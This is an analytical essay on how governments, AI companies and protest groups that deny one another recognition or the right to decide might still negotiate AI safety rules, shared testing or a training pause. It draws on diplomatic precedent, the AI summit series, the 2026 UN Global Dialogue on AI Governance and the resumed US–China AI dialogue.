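# Multilateral talks on AI safety between parties that do not recognise one another

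## What it means to refuse recognition, and who refuses it in AI

On 18 November 2026 Stan Shih, founder of the computer maker Acer, flew to Shenzhen as Taiwan's envoy to the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit, promising to engage "actively" with the other delegations, according to The Straits Times' *Taiwan's APEC envoy says he will speak with other members*. China, the host, claims Taiwan as its own territory, and neither formally recognises the other (The Straits Times, *Taiwan appoints Acer founder as APEC envoy*, 2026). World Journal's *APEC晚宴 習近平主動與施振榮握手合影* reported that President Xi Jinping offered Shih his hand at the banquet that evening.

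Governments have long held talks with parties whose status they deny, and efforts to make artificial intelligence safe may come to depend on similar arrangements. Frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, comes from a small number of companies, most of them American or Chinese. Proposals for limiting its dangers include common rules on how companies develop it; shared evaluation, in which outsiders as well as the developer test a model for dangerous abilities or behaviour; and a pause, an agreed halt or limit on training or releasing frontier models, for a set time or until some condition is met. Each would need at least the cooperation of several governments and companies. Protest groups, organised movements outside government and industry that oppose frontier development, also want to take part in these decisions. Some of these parties deny that others have any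 right to take part. Talks outside AI have long faced the same practical problem of including such parties and still producing results.

### Recognition, standing and legitimacy

To recognise a party is to accept it as what it claims to be, whether that is the lawful government of a state or the representative of a group of people. Standing is only an accepted right to take part in a particular negotiation, and a party can have it without recognition, as Shih did in Shenzhen. Legitimacy is an audience's belief that a party or forum has a rightful claim to decide or to be heard. A widely recognised government can have little legitimacy among its own citizens, and a company can have a seat at a summit even though many of the people affected think it should not be there.

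One form of refusal is to deny that the other party is a state or government. The Republic of Cyprus takes this position on the Turkish Republic of Northern Cyprus, which declared independence in 1983 and which only Turkey recognises.

Another kind of refusal is to deny that a party represents the people it claims to represent. Taiwan's government holds that China has no right to speak for the island internationally, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *China's harder stance toward Taiwan may impact 'equal participation'* (2025). Taipei could maintain this objection even if it recognised the People's Republic, because the objection is about whom Beijing can speak for.

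A party can also deny that an opponent has the right to decide something, even while fully accepting the opponent's identity and membership. For example, people who object to a company's plan to train a more powerful model usually accept that the company exists and that its chief executive speaks for it, but they think a company should not be making such a decision at all.

These kinds of refusal call for different remedies. A disputed state can take part under an agreed name, such as "Chinese Taipei", that leaves its status open. A group whose following is in doubt needs some proof of a mandate, such as the votes that Northern Ireland's parties had to win in 1996 to enter the talks there. When the dispute is over the right to decide, much depends on how the forum makes decisions and how binding they are. A party that would never agree to be bound by a vote may still join a body that only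 advises.

### What contact concedes in law

Legally, a state does not recognise another party by dealing with it unless it means to, and a good deal of diplomacy rests on this point. *Engagement without recognition* (Ker-Lindsay, 2015) examines how far a state can go in dealing with a contested state without recognising it. A contested state is a territory that has broken away and that some or all other states decline to recognise. The article draws mainly on Cyprus and Kosovo, with some material from Abkhazia. Ker-Lindsay wrote it after many conversations with officials who were unsure what they could safely do.

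Most lawyers hold that statehood depends on facts and not on other states' approval. The Montevideo Convention of 1933 lists those facts: a defined territory, a settled population, an effective government and an ability to enter into foreign relations. But recognition is a political act, and each state decides whom to recognise, when and why. Nobody else, including the United Nations, can decide for it. If recognition is a decision, no state can recognise another by accident. Ker-Lindsay quotes the jurist Hersch Lauterpacht, who wrote in the 1940s that "questionable inferences from conduct" cannot replace intention. Ker-Lindsay also quotes President Kennedy, who argued in August 1963 that the United States could join a nuclear test ban treaty alongside East Germany without recognising it.

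In practice, governments can have extensive contact without recognition. Diplomats avoid titles and buildings that suggest statehood. In northern Cyprus, for example, they meet "the leader of the Turkish Cypriot community", sometimes at the headquarters of a political party. The United States and the People's Republic of China ran liaison offices in the 1970s that did the work of embassies before Washington switched its recognition from Taipei to Beijing. Greece has gone about as far as Ker-Lindsay thinks a state can go without granting recognition. In March 2013 its foreign minister received Kosovo's at the ministry in Athens, and the press release used the visitor's official title but stated that Greece still did not recognise Kosovo.

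However, opening an embassy, appointing an ambassador or establishing full diplomatic relations amounts to recognition whatever a government says. A few states have also followed a policy of implied recognition, in which their conduct toward a territory replaces any announcement. New Zealand took this line on Kosovo in 2008, when its prime minister, Helen Clark, said that her government would "neither recognize nor not recognize". For such a state, every meeting counts as evidence of recognition, and disclaimers carry less weight. The policy is very rare, and New Zealand itself announced its recognition of Kosovo in November 2009.

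The rule also doesn't help a state that has already recognised a territory and wants to withdraw that recognition. It is less reliable for the "parent" state, from which the territory broke away, because other governments have often judged whether the parent has given up its claim by its behaviour, not its statements. China sees itself in a similar position toward Taiwan, so a disclaimer may reassure Beijing less than it reassures Athens.

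Multilateral meetings, which would include a forum on AI, are the most awkward case. Hardly anyone takes a meeting within a peace process for recognition, because everyone understands why the two sides are there. A summit on trade or technology gives them no such obvious reason to meet. Admission to an organisation of states counts as strong evidence of statehood, and outsiders may read even attendance as a step toward it. In 2011 Poland invited Kosovo to a summit of central and south-east European heads of state, with President Obama as a guest. Serbia, Romania and Slovakia said they would stay away. The Romanian and Slovak presidents eventually came, after being assured that no flags would be displayed and no communiqué signed.

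Giving up a final text to secure attendance was acceptable for a summit whose main purpose was to bring leaders together, but a conference on AI rules would need to produce one. The following year, in talks that the European Union brokered, Belgrade and Pristina agreed on a smaller concession. At regional meetings, Kosovo's name would carry an asterisk linked to a footnote containing the words "without prejudice to positions on status". This is a without-prejudice clause, which declares that nothing in a text changes anyone's position on a disputed status. It has generally been enough for Serbia to attend, and in October 2014 Kosovo's foreign minister went to a meeting in Belgrade.

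None of this resolves the political disputes. In January 2006 the British foreign secretary, Jack Straw, visited the Turkish Cypriot leader, Mehmet Ali Talat, at the presidential palace in northern Nicosia. The Foreign Office was careful to call the building Talat's office, but the president of Cyprus, Tassos Papadopoulos, still refused to see Straw.

Ker-Lindsay's analysis covers only states, and only the refusal to accept that another party is a state. By analogy, a government can meet a protest group while stating that it takes no position on the size of the group's following. But a party that helps a forum make binding rules can hardly still maintain that the forum has no right to make them, even if it attaches a disclaimer.

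### Whether recognition has to come first

Engagement without recognition means meeting, signing agreements or cooperating with a party while stating or implying that doing so does not amount to recognition. The European Union adopted such a policy toward Abkhazia and South Ossetia after the 2008 war between Russia and Georgia. Such policies are based on the idea that contact can begin at once on matters where both sides stand to gain, while the question of status can wait, perhaps indefinitely.

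Herbert Kelman, a social psychologist who worked for decades on the Israeli–Palestinian conflict, took a different view of negotiation itself. He argued that each people saw the conflict as a contest over national existence, in which acknowledging the other's claim meant giving up part of its own. Each therefore denied that the other was a nation with rights and worked to discredit it. When leaders did move toward talks, they described the terms in ways that frightened the other side off. Kelman thought no party would enter a negotiation that put its own right to exist in question. He concluded that negotiation requires a framework of mutual recognition that lets each side present its acceptance of the other as an affirmation of its own rights.

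The two views are closer than they seem. Kelman wanted a stage of contact before enemies negotiated or recognised each other, in which each side would learn that the other had factions and learn to tell what the other dreamed of from what it planned to do. The views still differ on whether parties can bargain over terms, and then keep to them, before either has accepted the other.

Kelman's argument also depends on the conflict threatening a people's existence. Taiwan and China may be in such a conflict, but a government and an AI company are not, and neither would have much reason to refuse a demand for mutual recognition. Two agreements can be used to test the thesis. Israel and the Palestine Liberation Organization exchanged letters of recognition for the Oslo accords of 1993, while the United States expressly withheld recognition from the Taliban in the Doha agreement of 2020.

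### Why parties refuse to talk

If contact concedes nothing in law, something else must explain why parties so often refuse it. In *Words of War*, the political scientist Eric Min used data on two centuries of wars between states and found that about 83 per cent of war-days passed without negotiations. He counts only talks in which official representatives make explicit proposals, directly or through a mediator, so he excludes contacts between private citizens and small talk in a corridor at the United Nations. Even allowing for this strict definition, states at war usually do not talk to each other.

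Min's main explanation is that an offer to talk looks like weakness to the enemy and to one's own supporters. In February 1964, Fidel Castro sent President Johnson a message through the television correspondent Lisa Howard, saying he hoped the two countries could negotiate their differences and asking Johnson not to mistake this hope for weakness. The message went by a back channel, a secret line of communication between opponents that either can deny, which also reduces the risk of looking weak.

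On this account, a party that talks risks worsening its reversion outcome, which is the best result it can expect if the talks fail. Min argues that failed talks can leave a party worse off, with a bolder enemy and an angry public, whereas many models of war assume that they change nothing. Failed talks can also leave a party better off, so some governments negotiate without wanting an agreement, to improve their position for the fighting that follows.

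Status is also at stake when a government deals with a group inside its borders. Melin and Svensson (2009), in *Incentives for Talking*, compared how outsiders offered mediation and how the parties accepted it in civil wars and wars between states. They reasoned that a government that accepts a mediator in a civil war gives the rebels legitimacy and sets a precedent for exceptions to its own sovereignty, while two states at war risk much less in this way. They therefore expected governments to accept mediation in civil wars only when the conflict is among the most serious, or when a settlement is worth more than the status it gives away. In their data, the two kinds of war did differ in the acceptance of mediation and, somewhat less, in how outsiders offered it. The role of a mediator's historical ties to one of the disputants also differed between them.

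In *The Negotiation Calculus* (2016), Kaplow argued that negotiating has its own benefits and drawbacks, separate from the harm done by the war and the terms of any deal. He predicted that parties to a civil conflict would avoid talks when they feared alienating foreign backers or their own constituents, when talks would lend legitimacy to the opponent or show weakness to other potential claimants, and when they could not identify a reliable partner. His statistical tests supported the argument. He also concluded that in some conflicts the parties would reach an agreement if they could overcome the drawbacks of meeting. In those conflicts, a forum's designers may do more good by changing how the parties meet than by improving the terms on offer.

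Greig and Keels (2019), in *Reputation and the occurrence and success of mediation in civil wars*, argue that governments resist mediation partly to show resolve to groups that have not yet rebelled. They expect this effect to be strongest in countries with several ethnic groups, especially where the state excludes some of them from power.

Kalin and Abduljaber (2020) extended Kaplow's approach with five merged datasets, counting all negotiation attempts in civil conflicts between 1989 and 2008, whether or not they succeeded. The burden of fighting still mattered, as military stalemate and rebel control of territory both appeared to lead to talks. The drawbacks of talking also mattered, including worries about the other side's legitimacy and reliability and about looking ready to make concessions. Two of the hypotheses they set out to test apply fairly easily to AI. One is that talks are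 more likely when a group has a known leader or spokesman, and the other is that they are more likely when it has ties to a legal political party. If a loose protest movement has neither, a minister has no obvious person to invite.

All of these studies concern armed conflict, so they apply only loosely to AI. An army in a stalemate loses people every week, which pushes its government toward talks despite the loss of status. A government that declines to meet an AI company's critics faces no such pressure, so refusal in AI may do less harm to the party refusing and may last longer. But the parties usually have less status at stake, since most of them do not dispute one another's right to exist.

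### The refusals in AI

Between governments, refusal to recognise statehood affects AI mainly in the case of Taiwan. Shih told reporters that Taiwan was indispensable to the AI industry and its supply chains, The Straits Times reported, and the claim is hard to fault, since the island's factories make most of the world's most advanced chips. Taiwan has no seat at the United Nations, and it disagrees with China about the terms on which it attends APEC. President Lai Ching-te says it attends on an "equal basis", while China's foreign ministry says the "Taiwan region" attends under the one-China principle (The Straits Times, *Taiwan is taking part in APEC China summit on an 'equal basis'*, 2026). The United States and China, by contrast, have had full diplomatic relations since 1979 and accept each other as states, but they can still deny each other, or an international body, the right to set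 terms for AI.

A government may well deny that a private AI company can settle questions of public safety for everyone, even though it seldom doubts that the company is what it claims to be. Companies also cannot sign intergovernmental treaties. They can reply that officials know too little about the models to write workable rules for them. The company has the models and the people who understand them, but only the government has the power to compel.

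Protest groups can refuse to recognise both companies and governments. They can deny that companies have the right to impose the risks of frontier AI on people who never agreed to bear them, and that a government that permits this represents its public. Companies and governments can in turn deny that the protesters represent the public, since nobody elected them. Dissident groups in the wider sense, which include a state's political opponents, face a stronger refusal, because their own government may treat a foreign invitation to them as a hostile act and stay away from any forum that issues one.

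### What each task asks of its participants

To make rules, the participants have to agree on a text, and those bound by it have to accept it, or at least accept the body that issued it. Disputed statehood is a manageable obstacle, because a state can sign a multilateral treaty without recognising the other signatories. Disputes over who has the right to decide are harder to resolve. Rules that governments write without the companies may not work, but involving the companies will make the rules look compromised to the companies' critics. A few refusals need not block the text if the forum adopts sufficient consensus, a decision rule that requires agreement from enough of each main camp but not from every participant.

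For shared testing, an outside tester must at least be able to put questions to a model. Some tests also require a version without its safeguards, records of how the developer trained it, or its weights, which are the numbers that training produces. Anyone who obtains the weights can run a copy of the model. Companies fear for their secrets, and a government may regard a rival's experts as spies. Access therefore depends largely on whom the testers represent. A company might admit a university team but refuse the same people if they came from a foreign ministry.

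One advantage of testing is that two parties can begin it quietly, without a summit. Ker-Lindsay found that states mostly avoid working-level contact with the officials of a contested state, even when they will meet its leader. They make exceptions for security matters such as terrorism and organised crime, which some officials meet regularly to discuss. Testing AI models for dangerous abilities seems a natural addition to these exceptions.

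A promise to pause training is worth little to a rival who cannot check whether it is being kept. Inspectors or instruments would have to monitor data centres and large stocks of chips, and the parties would have to agree on who may send them and into whose territory. Nearly everyone able to train a frontier model would also have to join, because a single capable developer outside the pause could use the time to overtake the rest.

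The talks carry the kind of risk Min describes. A government whose companies are behind would gain from a long negotiation if the leading companies slowed down in good faith while its own did not. Protest groups have the least to trade in such a bargain because they have no model to open and no training run to stop. But they can tell a suspicious public whether they believe the pause is real, and a government that has refused for years to meet them cannot count on them to say it is.

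## The UN Global Dialogue and the AI summits: who is let in

Before anyone can negotiate AI rules, testing or a pause, somebody has to decide who may take part, and governments have tried two methods. At the AI summits, a series that began in Britain in 2023, the host government chooses whom to invite. The UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which first met in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026, is open to every UN member state and to organisations that meet published registration rules. A summit host can exclude a party it finds awkward, or invite one that its allies would rather avoid, but it must defend each choice. The Dialogue's general rule avoids those disputes but admits many parties that may agree on very little.

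### The host's guest list

Britain held the first summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023 and invited 27 countries and the European Union. *The Future of the AI Summit Series* (Velasco, Martinet and colleagues, 2025), a policy memo from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, lists them all. The guests included the United States, China and India, two Latin American countries (Brazil and Chile) and three African ones (Kenya, Nigeria and Rwanda).

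The invitation to China caused a row in London. Liz Truss, a former prime minister, urged the government to withdraw it. Rishi Sunak, the prime minister, argued that a serious AI strategy had to at least try to engage all the leading AI powers. The programme was in effect a compromise that included China in discussing the dangers of frontier AI but not in the talks on testing. On the first day, all the invited governments met at ministerial level and signed the Bletchley Declaration on the risks of advanced AI. China, represented by a vice-minister, was among them. On the second day, a smaller group of leaders agreed a separate statement on safety testing, which does not list China among the participating governments.

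South Korea and Britain kept this format for the second summit, in Seoul in May 2024, with a day for ministers and a virtual meeting for the smaller group of leaders. China attended the ministers' meeting but did not sign their statement. The summit's main result was the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. Developers from North America, Europe, the Middle East and Asia, including a Chinese company, signed them and promised to present frameworks for managing risk at the next summit.

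France made the summit much broader in February 2025, expecting more than 90 countries in Paris and adding subjects such as culture and the future of work. This time the United States declined to sign the non-binding declaration and China signed it, according to *What the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Reveals About Global Power*, a commentary from CSIS, a Washington think tank. Britain, which had started the series, did not sign either. At the fourth summit, in New Delhi in February 2026, more than 80 countries, including the United States and China, endorsed a voluntary declaration.

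The series survived these reversals partly because each host could change the guest list, format and subject to suit the politics of the year. But an invitation gives a government standing at one meeting only, and a government that the host leaves out has no rule to appeal to. Velasco and colleagues also observe that the focus of each summit has largely followed the host's national priorities. A country that went to Bletchley to discuss catastrophic risk could then be asked to discuss jobs in Paris.

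### Who may come to Geneva

The UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), usually known as resolution 79/325, created the Dialogue and a scientific panel to inform it, and limited both to non-military AI. Spain and Costa Rica led the negotiations, and the Assembly adopted the text without a vote on 26 August 2025. The Dialogue meets once a year for up to two days, alternating between Geneva and New York. It involves "Governments and all relevant stakeholders", but the resolution does not define which stakeholders are relevant.

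The organisers controlled attendance through registration. Member states, UN observers, UN agencies and intergovernmental organisations with observer status could attend, according to CADE's *Global Dialogue on AI Governance inaugural meeting*, a notice from a civil society project on digital policy. Taiwan, which is neither a member nor an observer, could not send a delegation. On its registration page, the United Nations required each member state to list its delegation in a formal diplomatic note. Companies, universities and non-governmental organisations had to supply a nomination letter on official letterhead, signed by the head of the organisation or of the relevant department. Nobody could attend in a purely personal capacity.

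Requiring a letterhead is a modest demand, since an organisation only has to show that it exists and that the person attending speaks for it, not how many people it represents. A government can therefore sit near a campaign group without conceding that the group represents the public, which is the simplest form of standing without recognition. The requirement is harder to meet for a loose movement with no office or officers, whose members would have to attend under the name of an established organisation or not attend at all.

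Governments had no formal right to object to an organisation's attendance. For many General Assembly meetings, the UN circulates a list of organisations to member states, and an objection from one state can be enough to hold up a critic's admission. Neither resolution 79/325 nor the registration page contains such a procedure. The page does give the organisers a general power to review and confirm every registration, with no stated grounds for refusal and no appeal. The organisers were a joint secretariat of UN bodies that depend on the goodwill of governments. A government could have asked them privately to turn a group away, and outsiders could not easily have found out, because the rules did not require the organisers to announce refusals. It is not established whether any government made such a request.

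Lack of money or a visa can also keep people out. Selected participants from developing countries received travel support, but the UN lists only four contributors: two German political foundations, the ASEAN Foundation and the Slovak foreign ministry. The second Dialogue will take place in New York in May 2027, so foreign participants will need permission to enter the United States.

Attendance in Geneva was nevertheless large. The United Nations' *FAQ* counts delegations from 163 countries, more than 1,000 organisations and over 3,000 people, including six heads of state or government. *The EU at the AI for Good 2026 Summit*, from the European Union's diplomatic service (EEAS), gives higher figures of more than 170 countries and over 4,200 participants. Global Network Initiative's *Reflections on the Inaugural UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (2026) relays the co-chairs' lower figures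 of 2,200 participants from over 100 countries. By any of these counts, far more governments came than Britain had invited to Bletchley.

Organisations also helped lead the discussions. A member state and a stakeholder representative together chaired each of the four thematic discussions, on opportunities, divides between countries, safety and human rights. The co-chairs of the Dialogue reported in a letter published by the United Nations (2026) that their call for volunteers to lead these discussions drew 366 expressions of interest from almost 200 people and organisations.

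### A meeting with nothing to sign

The Dialogue ended with a summary that its co-chairs, the UN ambassadors of El Salvador and Estonia, wrote on their own authority. UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* lists the four areas of "emerging convergence" they reported: AI holds promise if countries weigh its opportunities against its risks; gaps in computing power, data and skills still determine which countries benefit; developers and governments must consider human rights, especially the protection of children, throughout the life of an AI system; and no government, company or institution can govern AI alone.

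The United Nations says it chose this form deliberately, so that every country can take part on an equal footing without the constraints of formal negotiation. The reasoning resembles the assurance that persuaded the Romanian and Slovak presidents to sit with Kosovo's representatives in Warsaw in 2011. If there is no text to sign, no government has to refuse to sign it, and attending does not imply accepting what the others say. A government can therefore send a speaker even if it denies the UN any authority over AI, and it can share a platform with campaigners even if it denies them any say over its policies, since neither it nor they have a vote.

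For the same reason, the summary binds nobody. The co-chairs decided what counted as convergence, and a participant who disagrees can say that the wording is the co-chairs' own. Outsiders also cannot tell from the summary which governments would accept a given rule. Even with the Paris declaration, which was voluntary, they could see which governments had not signed. Fewer parties took part in the Seoul commitments, but each company put its name to a promise that critics could later check. The four areas of convergence contain nothing comparable, and no agreement on shared testing or a pause.

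*UN Global Dialogue opens with urgent call for safe and inclusive AI* (2026), a press release from the ITU, the UN's telecommunication agency, promised developing countries "full standing to shape outcomes". They did have full standing to speak, but there was no negotiated outcome, so a powerful state gave up nothing by accepting them as equals.

The next stage will be a harder test. Resolution 79/325 instructs the co-chairs of the second Dialogue to hold intergovernmental consultations "to agree on common understandings on priority areas" for AI governance. These will feed into a review of the Global Digital Compact, the 2024 agreement from which the Dialogue grew. The consultations must take account of other stakeholders' contributions, but only governments will negotiate. Companies and campaign groups therefore lose their place beside the states once the process moves from exchanging views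 to agreeing on language. Governments that raised no objections in Geneva will also have specific wording to object to.

### What civil society made of it

Campaigners saw early on that civil society might be heard politely but have little influence. In April 2026 they asked the co-chairs to include civil society in the design, deliberations and follow-up, in a letter published by the Latin American digital rights group Derechos Digitales (2026).

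The organisers partly met the request on the design. They held months of consultations and received more than 1,500 written submissions. In *The UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, Aneja and Gupta (2026), of the research group Digital Futures Lab, report that civil society sent the largest share of the submissions and that more than half came from Asia and Africa. They also praise the organisers for asking how the Dialogue should work and what it could add to existing forums, but they could not see how, or how far, the organisers would use the answers.

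The deliberations drew more complaints. Global Network Initiative's *Civil Society Read Out Report* (2026), a joint assessment by five civil society coalitions, welcomes the Dialogue as a start but finds that women and Indigenous Peoples had too small a part in it, and that governments and other participants had few chances to talk to each other directly. The coalitions' practical requests include help with visas, confirmation for speakers once they are on the list, two weeks' notice of changes to panels, and a clearer account of a co-chair's role.

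The coalitions also wanted the co-chairs' summary to call for bans or moratoria on AI systems that pose unacceptable risks to human rights, and to make precaution the starting point for AI development. Neither request appears among the four areas of convergence. The co-chairs may have considered both, since they could hardly report agreement on a moratorium if governments had not agreed on one. But the omission shows that a seat gives its holder little influence when the only product is a list of points on which nearly everyone already agrees.

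Aneja and Gupta go further and question whether more dialogue is useful at all. They argue that researchers and affected communities had documented many of the harms long before Geneva, and that the UN lacks the authority to turn discussion into enforceable commitments. They want formal ways for evidence from civil society to shape the findings, and eventually mandatory disclosure and red lines. But governments found the Dialogue easy to attend because it had no such binding powers, and adding them would remove that advantage.

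All these critics were inside the process. The co-chairs came in person to the meeting that the Global Network Initiative, an alliance of companies, rights groups, investors and academics, held straight after the Dialogue. The critics' assessments are good evidence of how admitted organisations fared, but much weaker evidence about groups that reject frontier AI development altogether or that never applied.

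### Washington's objection and the replies to it

The United States did not call for a vote on resolution 79/325, but a month later it criticised the idea behind it. At a Security Council debate on 24 September 2025, Michael Kratsios, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, rejected "centralized control and global governance" of AI. The United States did not attend the launch of the Dialogue the next day, although Microsoft and Meta took part. This broke with earlier policy. As CSIS recounts, the United States had endorsed AI principles at the OECD, a group of mostly rich economies, during President Trump's first term, and under President Biden it had signed the Bletchley Declaration and led a General Assembly resolution on AI.

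The administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 objects that many international efforts promote burdensome regulation and cultural agendas at odds with American values, and are open to Chinese influence. The administration would prefer other countries to adopt American standards by buying American technology. Kratsios also called existential risk an "ideological fixation", and anyone who doubts that risk will see less need for a common body to manage it.

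Washington thus denies the UN's right to decide on AI, although the United States holds a permanent seat on the Security Council. It could still join a forum that only advises, and it did so at a low level in Geneva. Tanner, Kerry and colleagues (2026) report in *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* that a White House adviser, Katie Strickland, spoke there about adoption and economic growth. Aneja and Gupta nevertheless describe the country as absent or peripheral. The two accounts are compatible, since the United States was represented by an adviser at a meeting with more than 60 ministers.

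The scientific panel shows that governments may still oppose a body whose role is only advisory. Resolution 79/325 asks the panel's 40 members for one report a year that is relevant to policy but does not prescribe it. Members serve in a personal capacity and must disclose conflicts of interest. The co-chairs, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and the journalist Maria Ressa, declined to make policy recommendations in the first report because they thought this would politicise the evidence. The panel has very little power over governments, yet when the General Assembly voted on its membership in February 2026, the United States and Paraguay voted against, with 117 votes in favour. The American delegate called the panel an overreach of the UN's mandate.

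That same month the United States endorsed the New Delhi declaration, though Kratsios repeated at the summit that his government rejected global governance of AI. Washington therefore seems to object less to a voluntary text from a host government than to a UN body that can only write reports, but it had refused the equally voluntary Paris text a year earlier.

China took the opposite position at the Security Council. Its vice foreign minister, Ma Zhaoxu, wanted every country to take part in AI governance so that it would not become "a game of the club of wealthy nations". He also condemned technological barriers, a clear reference to American export controls. The World Internet Conference's *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2025), a Chinese-led study, argues for a system centred on the UN because data, algorithms and models cross borders too easily for any country's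 own rules to contain the risks.

CSIS sees China's support for the UN as a way to weaken American leadership and gain influence while Washington withdraws. Both powers also have groups smaller than the UN, whose members they choose. China is setting up the World AI Cooperation Organization, with a provisional headquarters in Shanghai. Twenty-nine countries signed the agreement to establish it in July 2026, according to Tanner and colleagues. The United States has Pax Silica, an initiative on supply chains for chips and AI with 24 signatories.

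Developing countries mostly backed the UN too, for different reasons. Iraq, speaking for the G77 and China, a large bloc of developing states, wanted the Dialogue to address unequal infrastructure and skills. Many governments stressed national sovereignty and the right of states to shape the scientific panel, whereas many Western governments wanted independent experts chosen on merit. The selection procedure partly met both demands. More than 2,600 people answered an open call, the Secretary-General recommended 40 of them, and the General Assembly made the appointments, with no more than two members of any one nationality. A government that demands an equal place for itself in a forum of all states may not want its own critics to have one.

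Despite the American refusal, other countries could agree on rules for AI within their own borders. But a pause on frontier training would have little effect without the United States. The panel's report estimates that the United States has about 75 per cent of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers, and China about 15 per cent.

### A small core and a wide outer circle

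Velasco and colleagues offer a way to combine a workable group with a broad one. Thirty people put their names to the memo before the Paris summit, including researchers at Tsinghua University and the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance, though not all of them endorsed every recommendation. It proposes two levels of membership for the AI summits, which it calls tracks. (Diplomats use "track two" for unofficial talks between experts. Here it means an outer circle of governments.)

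Track 1 would deal with the governance of advanced AI, including risks that cross borders. A country would qualify through its AI capabilities, its jurisdiction over leading developers, its concentration of experts or its regulation. The leading AI companies would also take part, perhaps as observers. Track 2 would discuss how AI can serve the public interest, with a wider set of countries that the host or the core group invites. The stated reasons are that a small group reaches concrete agreements more easily, and that countries with fewer resources already have a voice in global institutions.

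They name 16 possible members of the core. Seven are European: the European Union, five of its member states (France, Germany, Italy, the Netherlands and Spain) and the United Kingdom. China, India, Japan, South Korea, Singapore and Australia make up the six from Asia and the Pacific. The other three are the United States, Canada and the United Arab Emirates. None is in Africa or Latin America. Brazil, Chile, Kenya, Nigeria and Rwanda, which all signed the Bletchley Declaration, would move to the outer circle.

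Capability alone cannot explain this list. On the panel's figures for computing power, a strict test would admit two countries and exclude the Netherlands and Spain along with Brazil. The other criteria, talent and regulation, are matters of degree, and where the line is drawn happens to favour Europe. Excluded countries already suspect something close to this. *The Global Majority in International AI Governance* (Okolo and Raji, 2026) argues that states and companies with superior resources use them to entrench their control over governance, which then protects their lead. Membership criteria based on AI capability would make this advantage part of the rules.

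The division of subjects adds to the problem, because the core would discuss the dangers of AI while everyone else discussed its benefits. The African Union's AI strategy, which Okolo and Raji describe, lists its own dangers, including electronic waste, pressure on water supplies, unemployment and the erosion of African knowledge and cultural identity. Under the plan, African governments would have no assured place in the track that deals with risk. Some might not mind, since governments were the only group to put capacity-building first in the consultations before Geneva, and Track 2 would suit that priority. Most other groups put safety first, so the plan would serve governments in the outer circle better than campaigners there.

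Control over admission is the weakest point. Core members would choose the hosts from among themselves and form the committee that runs the series. The memo calls for periodic reviews of the membership criteria but gives countries outside the core no vote on them. A government that thought its exclusion unfair would have to appeal to the core members, who benefit from that exclusion.

The plan is easier to defend for testing and for a pause. Both depend on frontier developers and the governments with power over them, so adding a hundred countries without such developers would not bring any more training runs under a pause. The core would also include both the United States and China, which few existing technical bodies do. When the memo appeared, China belonged to neither the OECD nor the international network of AI safety institutes, and the memo warns that relying heavily on that network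 could put Beijing off. A core outside the UN would at least avoid Washington's objection to UN authority.

The plan confirms other countries' complaint when it comes to rules they will have to live under. Its reassurance that they can turn to global institutions is also weaker now that the country with the most computing power denies the main one any authority over AI. The plan recommends regular contact with the UN to strengthen the summits' legitimacy. A more convincing answer would be to let the outer circle elect a few members of the core and help set the criteria. The core could grow from sixteen participants to twenty without making agreement much harder, and Kenya or Brazil would then have a seat by right, whoever the host was.

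## The US–China dialogue of 2026: one agreement under two names

The United States and China recognise each other, so their officials needed no special formula to discuss AI, but they still dispute each other's good faith and right to shape the rules. Axios' *Trump aims to defy gravity with Beijing friendship summit* (2026) reports that, in a White House memo in the run-up to President Trump's visit to Beijing in May 2026, Kratsios accused Chinese entities of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal frontier AI from American companies. Over the summer, Chinese state media and commentators argued that Washington wanted AI talks because it feared that Beijing was getting ahead, and that Washington would tighten its controls on Chinese AI anyway (Asia Times, 2026). The two governments nevertheless set up a dialogue and agreed to warn each other of AI incidents.

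### Talks that stopped and started again

Xi Jinping and President Biden agreed to hold government talks on AI when they met near San Francisco in November 2023, according to Xinhua's *Xi, Biden agree to establish China-U.S. gov't talks on AI* (2023). Officials met in Geneva on 14 May 2024. World Journal's *落實元首共識 中國外交部：將與美展開AI議題政府對話* reports that China's Foreign Ministry led one delegation and the US National Security Council and State Department led the other. The two sides discussed the risks of AI and how to govern it globally, according to Tsinghua University's security research centre in Beijing (Tsinghua CISS, 2026).

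Geopolitechs' *China and the US agreed to hold the 2nd intergovernmental dialogue* reported that Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, later agreed with Chinese officials on a second round. That round never took place. The newsletter aisafetychina credits the Geneva meeting with one result, an agreement later in 2024 on the importance of human control over nuclear weapons. Official contact on AI safety then lapsed until 2026.

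Unofficial contact continued. For some years, the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, and the Tsinghua centre had brought together experts from both countries to support both governments and inform the public, as Brookings' *Laying the groundwork for US-China AI dialogue* explains. In November 2025, with the official talks still frozen, more than 30 people met in Dubai for another round, described in Tsinghua CISS's *The 13th China–U.S. Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence and International Security Successfully Held* (2025). They discussed how to sort AI risks into tiers, worked through scenarios and compared what each side meant by "loss of control".

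Experts at such meetings cannot commit their governments to anything, which makes the meetings easier to continue when relations are bad. The work in Dubai was still useful in practice, because two governments that intend to warn each other of serious incidents need a common scale for rating them, and a set of risk tiers could provide one. It is unclear whether officials later used the work.

The official talks resumed after Trump's visit to Beijing on 13–15 May 2026. Four days later, China's Foreign Ministry announced that the two presidents had agreed on a dialogue between their governments, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). Scott Bessent, the US treasury secretary, counted the planned talks among the visit's three most important achievements. According to World Journal, he said they would help keep the most advanced models away from non-state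 actors. This was a modest starting point, since rivals can both want to keep a weapon from terrorists without trusting each other.

The preparatory talks in September were part of tariff negotiations. Bessent and China's vice-premier, He Lifeng, met in New York on 20 September and in Washington on 23 September, according to World Journal's *美中經貿磋商達多項共識 就AI首次對話*. Xinhua's report on the New York meeting, *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026), has only one sentence on AI, at the end. China's Commerce Ministry later said that the two men had agreed to set up an AI dialogue within the trade talks and had already held its first session, according to Global Times' *China, US agree to convene the next AI dialogue*. The presidents therefore announced a dialogue that had already begun, and neither had to risk a public failure to start it.

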